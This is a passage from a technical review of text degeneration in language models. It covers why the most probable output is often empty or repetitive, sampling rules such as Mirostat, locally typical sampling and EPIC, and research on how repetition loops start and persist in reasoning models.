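| People avoid stating the obvious | The mode is dull or repetitive | Little trouble, since the input fixes what to say |
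| The mode has too little probability to matter | The mode is arbitrary | The mode is reasonable if only a few answers are possible |
| Low-entropy distractors | A trace of bad text can become the mode | Bad text must be common to become the mode |
| Model error | Trouble wherever the model has learned badly | The same |

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that low predictability is an intrinsic property of human language. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described maxims that people follow in conversation, such as giving as much information as the listener needs. A speaker who follows these maxims avoids stating the obvious, and so rarely chooses the most predictable word many times in a row. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that larger models trained on one word at a time are unlikely to solve the problem. Meister and colleagues make a related idea more precise by proposing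 that text seems human when its total surprise is close to the average for natural language, because people try to be both efficient and easy to understand.

The conjecture helps to explain why readers dislike very predictable text, but it explains less convincingly why models assign such text so high a probability. If writers avoid obvious continuations, those continuations are rare in the training corpus, and a predictor lowers its log loss by giving them low probabilities. Predicting one token at a time doesn't prevent this in principle, because the chain rule can express any distribution over texts. The conjecture also does little to explain empty translations, since a translator doesn't choose what information to convey and an empty translation conveys none.

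In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blame bad translations on the goal of finding the most probable one. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, then sampled 1,000 translations of each test sentence directly from the model's distribution. On text like the training data, the distinct translations in these samples covered an average of 16% to 58% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On the separate Nepali and Sinhala test sets, they covered less than 1%. Empty translations appeared for 3% to 33% of sentences, and for those sentences they made up an average of only 1.2 of the 1,000 samples.

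The samples also resembled human translations in length and choice of words, more closely than beam search did. Eikema and Aziz argue that criticising a model for its mode therefore says little about what the model has learned. Searching for the mode is the best policy only if a translation earns full credit for matching the correct one exactly and nothing for coming close. A more sensible goal is a translation that is similar to many probable ones. Their alternative, minimum Bayes risk decoding, draws a set of samples and picks the one with the highest average similarity to the rest:

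chosen text = the sample h that maximises (1/S) Σ u(y, h), summing over the S samples y

Here u measures similarity, so an empty translation scores badly because it resembles none of the others. With 30 samples, this method averaged 30.2 on METEOR, which measures similarity to a human translation, compared with 29.4 for beam search and 25.9 for a single sample. On the separate test sets, it scored about the same as beam search.

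This account explains why the mode is unrepresentative, but not why it is bad. An arbitrary choice from a set of mostly decent translations should usually be decent. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) accepts that the mode has too little probability to be a good basis for decisions, but examines what causes bad modes. The fixed-length results suggest that low probability alone isn't the cause, since those modes also had tiny probabilities and most were good. Distractors explain why the single most probable text tends to be bad.

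Stahlberg and Byrne attribute their results to model error. They argue that the models have a built-in bias towards short translations and fail to account for whether a translation conveys the meaning of the source. The most probable translation was empty half as often with their larger Transformer as with the smaller one, as one would expect if better models made fewer errors. When they applied the usual correction for length, exact search produced translations of about the right length but still scored slightly below the best beam search result.

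Bad modes can come from the data, the predictor or both. Yoshida and colleagues accept that model error is sometimes the cause. Their story model gave the empty ending a probability of about 4 or 5 in 10,000, although its story data was much cleaner than typical translation data. They attribute this to behavior left over from GPT-2's original training.

The threshold formula also holds when e is probability that the predictor wrongly gives to bad text. For a task with 2¹⁰⁰ good answers, an error of one part in a trillion would make the bad text the most probable output but make no visible difference to samples. Better training can reduce such errors, but is unlikely to reduce them to the required 10⁻³⁰ or so. So even when model error is the immediate cause, much of the problem comes from seeking the most probable text, which requires such accuracy.

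The tasks where modes fail fit this account fairly well. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. Alpaca's and Guanaco's empty modes generally came from much more open-ended questions. Translation falls in between, since a short sentence may have only a few good translations but a long one has many. The drop in the rate of empty modes, from 70.7% for LLaMA to 7.7% for Guanaco, is harder to interpret because Guanaco's extra training data always contained full replies, which would reduce both distractors in the data and errors in the predictor.

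None of this fully explains repetition loops. The distractor argument concerns the most probable whole text, but greedy decoding doesn't search for that. It loops only if the next token of the loop is the most probable one at every step. In the coin example this is true by construction, but in a language model it depends on the probabilities the predictor assigns after text has already repeated.

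### Decoding rules that aim for typical surprise

If good text is usually typical text, a decoding rule could aim for typical surprise instead of maximum probability. With a perfect predictor this would be unnecessary, because pure samples are typical almost by definition. Real predictors make small errors that can add up over a long text. Ahmed and Singh cite a bound on how far the surprise of a model's own text can drift from its surprise at human text:

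| surprise at human text − surprise at own text | ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (T ln V + ln(1/ε))

Here T is the number of tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and ε is an upper limit on the predictor's average excess loss per token. Even if ε is as small as 1/T, the right-hand side is larger than T ln V, the maximum entropy of a text of that length. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that an apparently accurate predictor's samples are as predictable as human text. The bound describes the worst case, but GPT-2's pure samples were much less predictable than human text.

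*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) proves that a procedure exists that corrects the mismatch without increasing log loss, but it is impractical to run.

*Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) uses feedback to keep the surprise per token near a target set by the user. At each step, it estimates how steeply the probabilities fall from the most likely token to the least likely, and uses this to choose k for top-k sampling. It then draws a token and compares that token's surprise with the target. The next k tends to be smaller if the token was more surprising than the target, and larger if it was less surprising.

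In tests on a small GPT-2, a fixed cutoff could fail in two ways. With a low k or p, surprise fell as the text grew longer and the output became repetitive, which Basu and colleagues call the boredom trap. With a high k or p, surprise rose and the output became incoherent, which they call the confusion trap. Mirostat avoided both by holding surprise near its target.

They also found that the amount of repetition depended on how surprising the text was to the model, and hardly at all on the sampling rule. Repetition of longer phrases almost disappeared above about 2.5 to 3 bits per token. The link is partly circular, because repeated text is predictable and so a loop lowers the average surprise. Still, users can avoid loops by controlling surprise directly, without tuning k or p for every model and text length.

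*Locally Typical Sampling* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step as the target for a token's surprise. The method ranks every token by how far its surprise is from that entropy, keeps the closest tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share τ, and samples from those.

The four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin shows how this differs from nucleus sampling. The distribution has an entropy of 1.21 nats.

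| Word | Probability | Surprise (nats) | Distance from entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| the | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| your | 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.68 |
| that | 0.08 | 2.53 | 1.31 |

With τ = 0.2, one of the settings in the paper, the rule keeps only "the", even though "all" is more probable. Nucleus sampling at p = 0.2 would keep only "all". When the predictor is nearly certain of the next token, the two rules usually keep the same tokens. This may also explain why beam search works well for translation, where the predictor is often confident and the most probable tokens are the typical ones.

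As evidence for the rule, Meister and colleagues show that the surprise of words in human text clusters around the model's entropy at each step. The clustering is informative, but it is less informative that the differences between surprise and entropy centre near zero, because entropy is by definition the average surprise when the model's predictions are accurate. In a story-writing test with a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, typical sampling received average human ratings of 4.13 and 4.15 at its two settings, while other sampling rules received between 4.09 and 4.13. The standard errors were 0.02, so these differences are too small to mean much. Typical sampling's repetition scores of 0.30 and 0.31 were better than top-k's 0.35, but no better than the 0.30 of nucleus sampling at p = 0.95.

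Choosing typical tokens one at a time doesn't guarantee a typical text. For the coin, heads has a surprise of 0.36 nats and tails 1.20, so heads is closer to the entropy of 0.61. For any τ up to 0.7, locally typical sampling would keep only heads and produce the same unbroken run as greedy decoding.

Ahmed and Singh's 2026 method, EPIC, looks further ahead. For each candidate token it estimates the entropy of the text that is likely to follow, and adjusts the token's probability accordingly:

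new probability ∝ original probability × e^(−α × future entropy)

α is chosen to minimise log loss on a separate set of texts. Ahmed and Singh prove that this choice matches the model's average future entropy to that of the real text and never makes log loss worse. Computing future entropy for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow, so EPIC uses upper and lower bounds on the entropy to rule out most candidates without evaluating them.

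Language models used as judges rated EPIC's stories and summaries above those from common sampling rules, and EPIC also did better on mathematical reasoning. Ahmed and Singh suggest that the method discourages both repetitive and incoherent text, but when α is positive, the formula always favours tokens that lead to more predictable text. It can correct a model that is too random on average, but it may not prevent a particular text from falling into a loop.

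Ding and colleagues set no target for surprise at all. Their method, Variance-Calibrated Modulation, changes the raw score of each token before any sampling takes place:

new score = z + α × [(z − z₀) − c × σ]

Here z is the token's original score and z₀ is its score with no context, so the difference z − z₀ favours tokens whose scores the context raises. This is close to the mutual information score that Li and colleagues used to avoid generic replies. The last term penalises repetition by multiplying c, the number of times the token has appeared in the last 128 tokens, by σ, the spread of the scores at that step. Ding and colleagues scale the penalty by σ because a fixed penalty can be too weak to break a loop when the predictor is confident and strong enough to damage the text when the predictor is uncertain.

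Adding the method to nucleus sampling cut the share of repeated two-token sequences from 81% to 59% for Qwen3-8B and from 17% to 13% for LLaMA-3-8B. Two language models used as judges also rated the new Qwen3-8B texts as better. The best value of α depends on the task. Open-ended writing benefits from a strong adjustment, but mathematics needs a weak one because a correct derivation has to repeat its symbols.

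## How a repetition loop begins

Greedy decoding enters a loop when the most probable next tokens repeat a phrase already in the text, and it stays in the loop as long as they keep repeating it. Staying in a loop is easier to explain than entering one, because a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats. The first repetition needs a separate explanation, since nothing has repeated before it.

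*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines why repetition loops occur in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It identifies a key cause as errors in learning, which are differences between the probabilities a model has learned and those of its training text.

### Loops in competition mathematics

The researchers tested nine open reasoning models on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. For each problem they generated 20 answers at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per answer. They counted an answer as looping if it contained any string of 30 tokens at least 20 times. A looser threshold of 10 tokens appearing 10 times would raise one model's rate from 30% to 84%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a formula the solution used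 repeatedly.

Most of these models come from distillation, in which developers train a student model on answers from a usually larger teacher model. The table shows how often some of them looped at a temperature of 0.

| Model | Teacher | Looping answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | none | 4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
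| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | OpenAI o3-mini | 43% |

The comparison between OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher is the best evidence that errors in learning cause loops. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities exactly, greedy decoding would make it loop in about 4% of answers. It looped in 30%, so most of its loops must come from something it failed to learn.

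Models also tend to loop more on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8, then compared greedy answers to the hardest and easiest thirds. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then kept repeating a sentence about how to present it, which can happen only after a model has solved the problem.

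Ordinary chat models often looped much less than reasoning models from the same families. One likely reason is that reasoning models learn from text that frequently restates facts, backtracks and starts again, so they have more opportunities to return to an earlier point.

Model size predicts looping less reliably than the table suggests. Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, tested models on LoopBench, a set of 700 long calculations and logic puzzles of kinds that tend to cause loops, and found no significant correlation between looping and size. But loops of digits and loops of statements followed different trends. From the 8-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, loops of digits rose from 19% to 26% of answers, while loops of statements fell from 10% to 4%. In the distilled Qwen models, loops of statements also fell, from 45% at 7 billion parameters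 to 36% at 32 billion. Larger models may therefore be less prone to repeating statements but no less prone to repeating digits.

### Two loops in detail

OpenThinker3-1.5B's greedy answers begin looping in two different ways. In one problem, twelve letters are paired into six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly restated that each word consists of its two letters in order.

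Pipis and colleagues cut the text where the final loop began and had both the student and the teacher continue it. All five of the student's greedy continuations looped, but none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had OpenAI's GPT-5 check them for the insights needed to solve the problem. GPT-5 found at least one insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's. The student gave so little probability to useful steps that even sampling rarely produced them.

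The other problem is to count the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model made good progress, then made a mistake that led to a contradiction. It restarted the analysis several times, each time making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction. In this case, the model kept taking the same wrong step rather than avoiding new ones.

After escaping that loop, the model fell into another while listing sets of digits that add up to 17. The teacher had recovered easily from the earlier contradiction, but all five of its greedy continuations from this later point also looped. Muddled text can apparently lead even a better model into a loop.

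### A hard step beside an easy one

Pipis and colleagues attribute the letter problem to what they call risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the next step in the training data is the correct one with probability 1 − p and an easy one, such as restating a fact, with probability p. The easy step is always the same, but the correct step is different for each of n equally common kinds of problem, which the model can't tell apart.

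The model must therefore use the same probabilities for every kind of problem. If q₀ is its probability for the easy step, and qᵢ its probability for the step that is correct in problems of kind i, its average log loss is

loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) × (ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)

The probabilities that make this as small as possible are

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) / n

A strictly proper scoring rule should produce this result. If a model can't tell which kind of problem it has, its best forecast for each step is how often that step occurs overall, and each correct step occurs in only one of the n kinds of problem.

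With p = 0.3, the probabilities are as follows:

| Correct steps the model can't tell apart | Probability of each | Probability of the easy step | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | The correct step |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | One of the two, right half the time |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.30 | The easy step |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.30 | The easy step |

Greedy decoding switches to the easy step once n exceeds (1 − p) / p, or about 2.3 in this example. Pure sampling would still usually move forward, because the forward steps have a total probability of 0.7. But greedy decoding compares steps individually, and each forward step has a probability below 0.3.

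Low-entropy distractors can be more probable than good texts for a similar reason, but a distractor can be the mode even when the predictor is perfect. In this example, a better predictor would recognise the problem and assign the full 0.7 to the correct step, which greedy decoding would then choose.

An easy step causes a loop only if it leads the model back to the same choice. Restating a fact can do this because it doesn't advance the solution. If the model then assigns nearly the same probabilities as before, it will restate the fact again under greedy decoding.

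A step in real text usually takes many tokens, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time. If all the possible correct steps began with the same word, that word would receive their combined probability, and greedy decoding might choose it. The formula therefore shows how a loop can start but can't predict exactly when one will.

### The star-graph experiment

To test this explanation, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to navigate a star graph, which is like a simple maze. A start point leads to a junction, five separate paths lead out from the junction, and the goal is at the end of one of them. Each training example lists all the connections, with new random labels for the points, and names the start and the goal. It then gives a walk that eventually reaches the goal. At each point, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start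 with probability 0.3.

The only hard choice is at the junction, because everywhere else there is just one way forward. Earlier research found that models trained to predict the next token often fail to learn which path to take there. If the model can't tell the five paths apart, it should give each a probability of 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. The model can learn the jump back to the start without knowing the right path, so that jump should keep its probability of 0.3, which is now the highest. Greedy decoding would then go back and forth between the start and the junction, whereas with the true probabilities it would go straight to the goal.

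The trained model, with about 85 million parameters, behaved much as predicted. Under greedy decoding, only 5.48% of its walks reached the goal, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random. When the researchers shortened the paths, which makes the choice at the junction easier to learn, the loops disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect.

The choice can also be hard because the model is small. On a version of the shorter maze with more possible labels, a 12-layer model never looped under greedy decoding. A 2-layer model returned from the junction to the start about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer model about 53 times.

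The small models also gave too much probability to jumping back, which the formula does not predict. Averaged so that each walk counts equally, they gave it 0.36 with two layers and 0.53 with one, compared with a true value of 0.3. The researchers suggest that networks learn common, simple actions first, but they have not tested this thoroughly. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which they retrained the models after finding an error in how the training code handled padding. The correction changed some findings on overestimated jumps but not the main conclusions.)

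### Small errors that persist

The divisibility problem involves a different kind of error, which Pipis and colleagues reproduced by changing the walks in the maze. Each new walk follows one of the five paths, chosen at random, to its end. If the goal isn't there, the walk returns to the start and repeats the process. A perfect predictor gives each path a probability of 0.2, so there is no hard choice to learn.

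The trained model came close to these probabilities, but small errors made some paths slightly more probable than others. The same path ranked first on 80.46% of pairs of consecutive visits to the junction, so greedy decoding often repeated a path. If the errors had varied from one visit to the next, it would have tried different paths and soon reached the goal. Instead, it reached the goal in only 44.43% of mazes and took its most frequent path 11.84 times on average. At temperatures above 0, accuracy was about 99%.

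Some of the persistence comes from the probabilities the model has learned, though the model may also copy its own earlier choice, which is now part of the context. The second-ranked path stayed the same on 60.29% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes it. If the rankings were independent, they would agree only 20% of the time.

The model's predictions are nearly correct in this experiment, so much of the repetition comes from the decoding rule. Even if the model gave each path a probability of exactly 0.2, greedy decoding would have to break a five-way tie. If it always broke the tie the same way, it would repeat one path forever, just as it produces an unbroken run of heads from a coin biased toward heads.

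A small change to the training data removed these loops. The researchers made repeated paths less likely in the walks by taking 0.1 from the probability of each path already tried and sharing it among the others. After one failed attempt, the path just tried has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four has 0.225, a gap too large for small errors to reverse. A model trained on these walks reached the goal in every maze under greedy decoding and never repeated a path. This suggests that training reasoning models on text in which a new approach follows a failed one could help, although the experiment tested only a simple maze.

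The two kinds of error can also combine. In a maze with ten paths, the training walks took the correct path with probability 0.5 and each of four wrong ones with probability 0.125. Suppose the model can't recognise the correct path but, after one failed attempt, can recognise the path it just tried. Its best prediction is then 0.125 for that path and about 0.097 for each of the other nine, which share the remaining 0.875 equally. Greedy decoding therefore returns to the path that just failed. In the experiment, greedy decoding found the goal only 15.0% of the time, compared with 79.8% at temperature 1.

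This may be closer to what happened in the divisibility problem. When the researchers sampled continuations from the first contradiction at temperature 0.7, the teacher corrected the mistake in all 50 and the student in only 19, so the student's error was fairly large.

### Repetition as a fallback

Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues linked repetition to a lack of knowledge in *From Loops to Oops* (2024). Using greedy decoding, they asked models to list 25 answers to questions that have at most 15 correct ones, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. When a model ran out of correct answers, it usually repeated earlier answers or made up new ones.

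Larger models repeated themselves less than smaller ones but made up more answers. Training a model for longer had the same effect. Within a single list, the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models, nearly always gave correct answers first, then false ones, then repeats.

Asking for 25 answers when there are only five almost forces a model to repeat answers or give false ones. But the pattern remained when Ivgi and colleagues left the number out. From smaller to larger Pythia models, the average number of repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while the number of false answers rose from 2.9 to 6.2.

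These results fit the idea that copying an item already on the list is easier than producing a new one. When a model lacks the information to produce the next item, it spreads its probability for a new answer over many candidates. The study didn't measure those probabilities, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

Duan and colleagues found a similar trigger in reasoning models. Loops of statements often began when a model could neither solve a problem nor stop trying. Sentences starting with words such as "But" and "Wait" became more frequent, and the model rephrased the same ideas before it began to repeat whole sentences. Counting repeated strings therefore detects a loop only after the reasoning has been circular for some time.

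*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted a loop whenever a model repeatedly resumed from a line of reasoning it had already found to be wrong, a definition that can catch circular reasoning earlier. Under greedy decoding, 83% of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen model's failed answers to AIME 2025 problems contained such loops, compared with 48% under nucleus sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 52% and 38%.

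### Temperature as a stopgap

Raising the temperature helps a model leave a loop, but Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap because it does not fix the errors in learning.

They measured how much this hurt performance in a version of the maze where the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths. At the junction, a walk took the correct path with probability 0.5, took one of the four wrong paths with a total probability of 0.2, and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A model that can't tell the paths apart would give the correct one a probability of 0.14. At a temperature of 1, the trained model needed an average of 67.4 steps, while a perfect learner would need 24.6. The trained model reached the goal within the length limit 72.25% of the time, and a perfect learner would nearly always reach it.

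Temperature works much better when the errors are small. In the maze where all five paths were equally likely, the trained model needed 29.56 steps at temperature 1, and a perfect learner needed 29.92. The OpenThinker students were more like the harder case. Raising the temperature largely eliminated their loops, but their answers remained much longer than their teacher's.

Ivgi and colleagues found that raising the temperature for factual questions reduced repetition but produced more false answers and fewer correct ones. A reader may not notice an invented answer as easily as a repeated one.

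Developers generally recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026). The model card for Qwen3.6-27B, as reproduced on the company Interfaze's website, recommends 1.0 for general tasks that use reasoning and 0.6 for precise coding. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel quotes advice to run the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at a temperature of 1.0 with a presence penalty of 1.5 for reasoning tasks when its thinking mode is off. The presence penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely.

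Some developers of closed models no longer let users adjust the temperature. Google had already advised against low temperatures for Gemini 3, and in *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* it now tells developers to remove the temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom values for these settings and returns an error if a user sets a frequency or presence penalty, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out all three settings, and some values return an error. These restrictions are weak evidence about loops, since a company may have other reasons for fixing how its models sample.

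Closed models looped much less than most open ones in the LoopBench tests. Duan and colleagues recorded loops in 5.3% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.7% from Claude Opus 4.1, both with extended reasoning on. Neither model looped in any of its AIME answers. Both models are now well over a year old.

For more recent models, much of the evidence comes from users. In the Google developer forum post *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a user reported endless loops in 3% to 5% of requests when sending more than 100 at once. The model kept checking one value after another until it reached the length limit. In the Nvidia forum discussion *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, another user described endless repetition that continued with the recommended settings and several others. These reports show that newer models can still loop, but not how often they do so in normal use.

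### What a few looping examples can do

Errors in learning explain how a model first returns to an earlier point, but not why it becomes more likely to return as the loop continues. When OpenThinker3-1.5B's answers looped, the highest next-token probability rose towards 1 after the final loop began. Pipis and colleagues showed that a very small amount of repetitive training data can cause this increase.

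They returned to the maze with the hard choice at the junction and replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that go back and forth between the start and the junction forever. These examples were too few to change the model's predictions much early in a walk. But as a greedy walk kept returning to the start, the probability of another return rose towards 1 in most cases. In a model trained without the looping examples, it stayed close to 0.3.

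A perfect predictor would do the same. In an ordinary training walk, one round trip from the start to the junction and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Six in a row have a probability of 0.21⁶, or about 0.00009, which is less than a tenth of the 0.001 share of examples that loop forever. After six round trips, a perfect predictor would put the probability that the walk is one of those examples at over 90%, and would predict that it keeps looping.

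That inference would be sound for text in the training data. During generation, however, the six round trips appear only because greedy decoding chose them. The model computes the same probabilities for a given text whether it came from the training data or from the model's own output.

The looping examples made existing loops much worse. At a temperature of 0.2, in the version without exploration, they raised the average number of returns to the start from 6.16 to 33.52 and cut accuracy from 19.83% to 9.95%. But they did not create loops in the model that had learned to avoid paths it had already tried. Under greedy decoding, that model still reached the goal every time without repeating a path.

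## Why a repetition loop is hard to leave

A phrase's probability rises each time it repeats, an effect researchers call self-reinforcement. This can turn one stray repeat into a loop that greedy decoding never leaves. Pipis and colleagues had to add looping examples to produce self-reinforcement in their maze model, but ordinary language models show it without them.

### How each repeat makes the next more likely

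Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect by repeating sentences by hand. For example, they measured how the probability a model gives "oranges" after "I love" changes when the context already contains one or more copies of "I love oranges".

Researchers took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia and 1,000 from books, and made another 1,000 from random words. They fed 100 consecutive copies of each sentence to a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles, and recorded the probability of every word in every copy. Over 90% of words were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The average probability rose almost steadily with further copies, then levelled off. The share of repeated words that were the model's top choice, which greedy decoding would pick, also rose.

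Repeating a sentence raised its probability more when the sentence was probable to begin with. Sentences from Wikipedia and books gained probability faster than strings of random words, and reached high probabilities after a few copies. Greedy decoding tends to produce probable sentences, so its output is especially likely to start a loop.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, found a similar pattern in GPT-2. They placed up to three copies of a sentence after the opening of an unrelated article and measured how closely GPT-2's next words matched the sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the first sentences of real articles, the average match rose from 0.15 after one copy to 0.49 after three. For sentences from GPT-2's own loops, it rose from 0.45 to 0.89. The loop sentences probably started higher because they had already caused a loop once, but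 the rise for real sentences shows that repeating ordinary text also makes GPT-2 more likely to continue repeating it.

How hard a loop is to leave also depends on the decoding rule. Greedy decoding stays in the loop even if each repeated token has a probability of only 0.3, as long as no other token has a higher one. Pure sampling stays in the loop only if it draws every token of the phrase again. If each token has probability q, it completes another copy of a 10-token phrase with probability q¹⁰. That is 35% when q is 0.9, 90% when q is 0.99, and 99% when q is 0.999, and the expected number of further copies is about 0.5, 9 and 99 respectively. Sampling can therefore escape easily from a loop that has just begun, but much less easily from one that has run for a while.

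### Whether the rise is an error

Commenters on *EfficientZero*, a forum post about a program that learns to play Atari games, debated what they called the "repetition trap". One found it troubling because any search for high-likelihood text ends in repetition, so more computing power doesn't reliably produce better text. This commenter argued that people would give endless repetition little probability because they would assume it has to stop at some point. The commenter also saw no sign that larger models had solved the problem, and had never seen it in image models that predict one piece of a picture at a time.

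A second commenter replied that a high probability for further repetition is the correct prediction. A human writer would stop repeating, but would not have produced the repeated text in the first place. Before seeing any text, a predictor should give nearly all its probability to ordinary documents and very little to strange ones that repeat themselves. Each repeat is then evidence that the document is one of the strange ones.

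Suppose that the prior odds of a repeating document are one to a million. Suppose also that the next sentence repeats the last one 99% of the time in a repeating document and 1% of the time in an ordinary one. Each repeat is then 99 times likelier in a repeating document, so after n repeats

odds of a repeating document = 99ⁿ / 1,000,000

| Repeats so far | Odds | Probability of a repeating document | Probability of another repeat |
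|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.0098 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 96 | 99% | 98% |

The prior makes little difference because each repeat multiplies the odds by 99. Another commenter observed that someone reading *Moby-Dick* would consider serious repetition absurdly unlikely, but even a prior 1,000 times lower would delay the change by only one or two repeats.

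As one commenter pointed out, a reader can be sure that the text will eventually stop repeating and still expect at least one more copy. The probability of the next copy rises with each repeat, even though the probability of the whole run falls.

The likelihood of a looping text falls very slowly as the loop continues, which explains why search tends to find loops. In the example, entering the loop lowers the log-likelihood by about 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million, and each further copy lowers it by only about 0.01. At GPT-2's perplexity for human writing, a 10-token sentence has a log-likelihood of about −25 nats. Writing it once and repeating it 19 times gives a 200-token text with a log-likelihood of about −39, compared with about −503 for typical human text of that length. This implies that a better search over whole texts would find the loop more reliably, although one commenter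 suggested that such a search would learn to avoid the first misstep.

Evidence on larger models partly supports each side. The second commenter predicted that larger models would start repeating less often, but would still give repetition a high probability once it had begun. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's OPT models with greedy decoding. Repetition fell sharply as model size increased to 6.7 billion parameters, but the gains then shrank, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

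Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the openings of human sentences and generated up to 300 tokens by greedy decoding. The 70-million-parameter model looped 99% of the time, and the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models both looped about 83% of the time. The probability of the repeated phrase rose more sharply in the larger models, as the second commenter's argument would suggest. Loop rates levelled off between the two larger models, which supports the first commenter's doubts about scale. But greedy decoding can loop even with a perfect predictor, as the biased coin shows, so better predictions alone may never remove every loop.

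The comparison with image models is weaker. It rested on one person's impression of hundreds of sampled images, and text sampled at random rarely loops either. Holtzman and colleagues found loops in 0.22% of GPT-2's pure samples, and Chiang and Chen found them in under 1% of texts for every sampling rule they tried. At a rate of 0.22%, 400 samples would contain about one loop, so finding none in a few hundred images does not show that image models are different.

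Xu and colleagues' results with random sentences are a more serious problem for the second commenter's argument. An ordinary document almost never contains the same ten random words twice by chance, so a single repeat should be overwhelming evidence of copying. A perfect predictor would probably become confident sooner for random strings than for plausible sentences, but the model's probabilities rose faster for plausible ones. The model also had few examples of repeating documents to learn from, because only 0.02% of the sentences in its Wikipedia training text were consecutive repeats. Correctly judging the kind of document may explain part of the rise, but some of it probably comes from a more general tendency to copy.

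### Exposure bias

A different explanation is exposure bias, the tendency for errors to grow once the context contains the model's own output. Pretraining uses teacher forcing, which shows the model only human text, so an early mistake creates a context unlike anything in training and leads to more mistakes. Researchers first noticed the problem in 1989 in a self-driving vehicle that learned by imitating a human driver. The driver rarely made the system's mistakes, so the system had few examples of how to recover from them.

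Chiang and Chen reasoned that if exposure bias causes loops, the text before a loop must contain mistakes, and those mistakes must be serious enough to push the network's internal state away from the states that human text produces. They tested both conditions on GPT-2.

In the first test, the researchers compared 50 pairs of passages by hand, each with a human continuation and GPT-2's greedy continuation up to where the looping phrase first appeared. They identified GPT-2's text in 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In the second test, they counted how many internal states from human text lay close to each state from generated text. The count fell quickly as greedy texts grew longer, but only slightly for sampled texts. About 93% of the greedy texts ended in a loop, compared with 74% in Holtzman and colleagues' work, partly because two consecutive copies were enough to be counted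 as a loop.

Both conditions must hold if exposure bias causes the loops, but they could also hold for other reasons. Greedy decoding from a perfect predictor would produce unusual text too. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models recovered from their own repetitive text when they continued it by pure sampling. The experiments show that loops and unfamiliar contexts occur together, and Chiang and Chen conclude only that exposure bias is probably a partial cause.

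Exposure bias and the document argument both trace a loop back to a misstep by the model. If exposure bias is the cause, the unfamiliar context after the misstep makes the model's probabilities unreliable. Under the document argument, the probabilities may be correct for the text on the page, and the problem is that the repeated text came from the model instead of from a document that repeats.

### How the network copies

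Most current language models are transformers, which carry information between tokens through parts called attention heads. At each position, a head gives every earlier token a weight and passes on a mixture of their information, mostly from the tokens with the highest weights.

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more probable. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the model kept repeating a sentence about the "South Crater" on the Moon. At each new "South", an induction head would attend to the "Crater" that followed each earlier "South" and make "Crater" more probable again. Every token in a loop has an earlier occurrence to match, and each repetition adds another.

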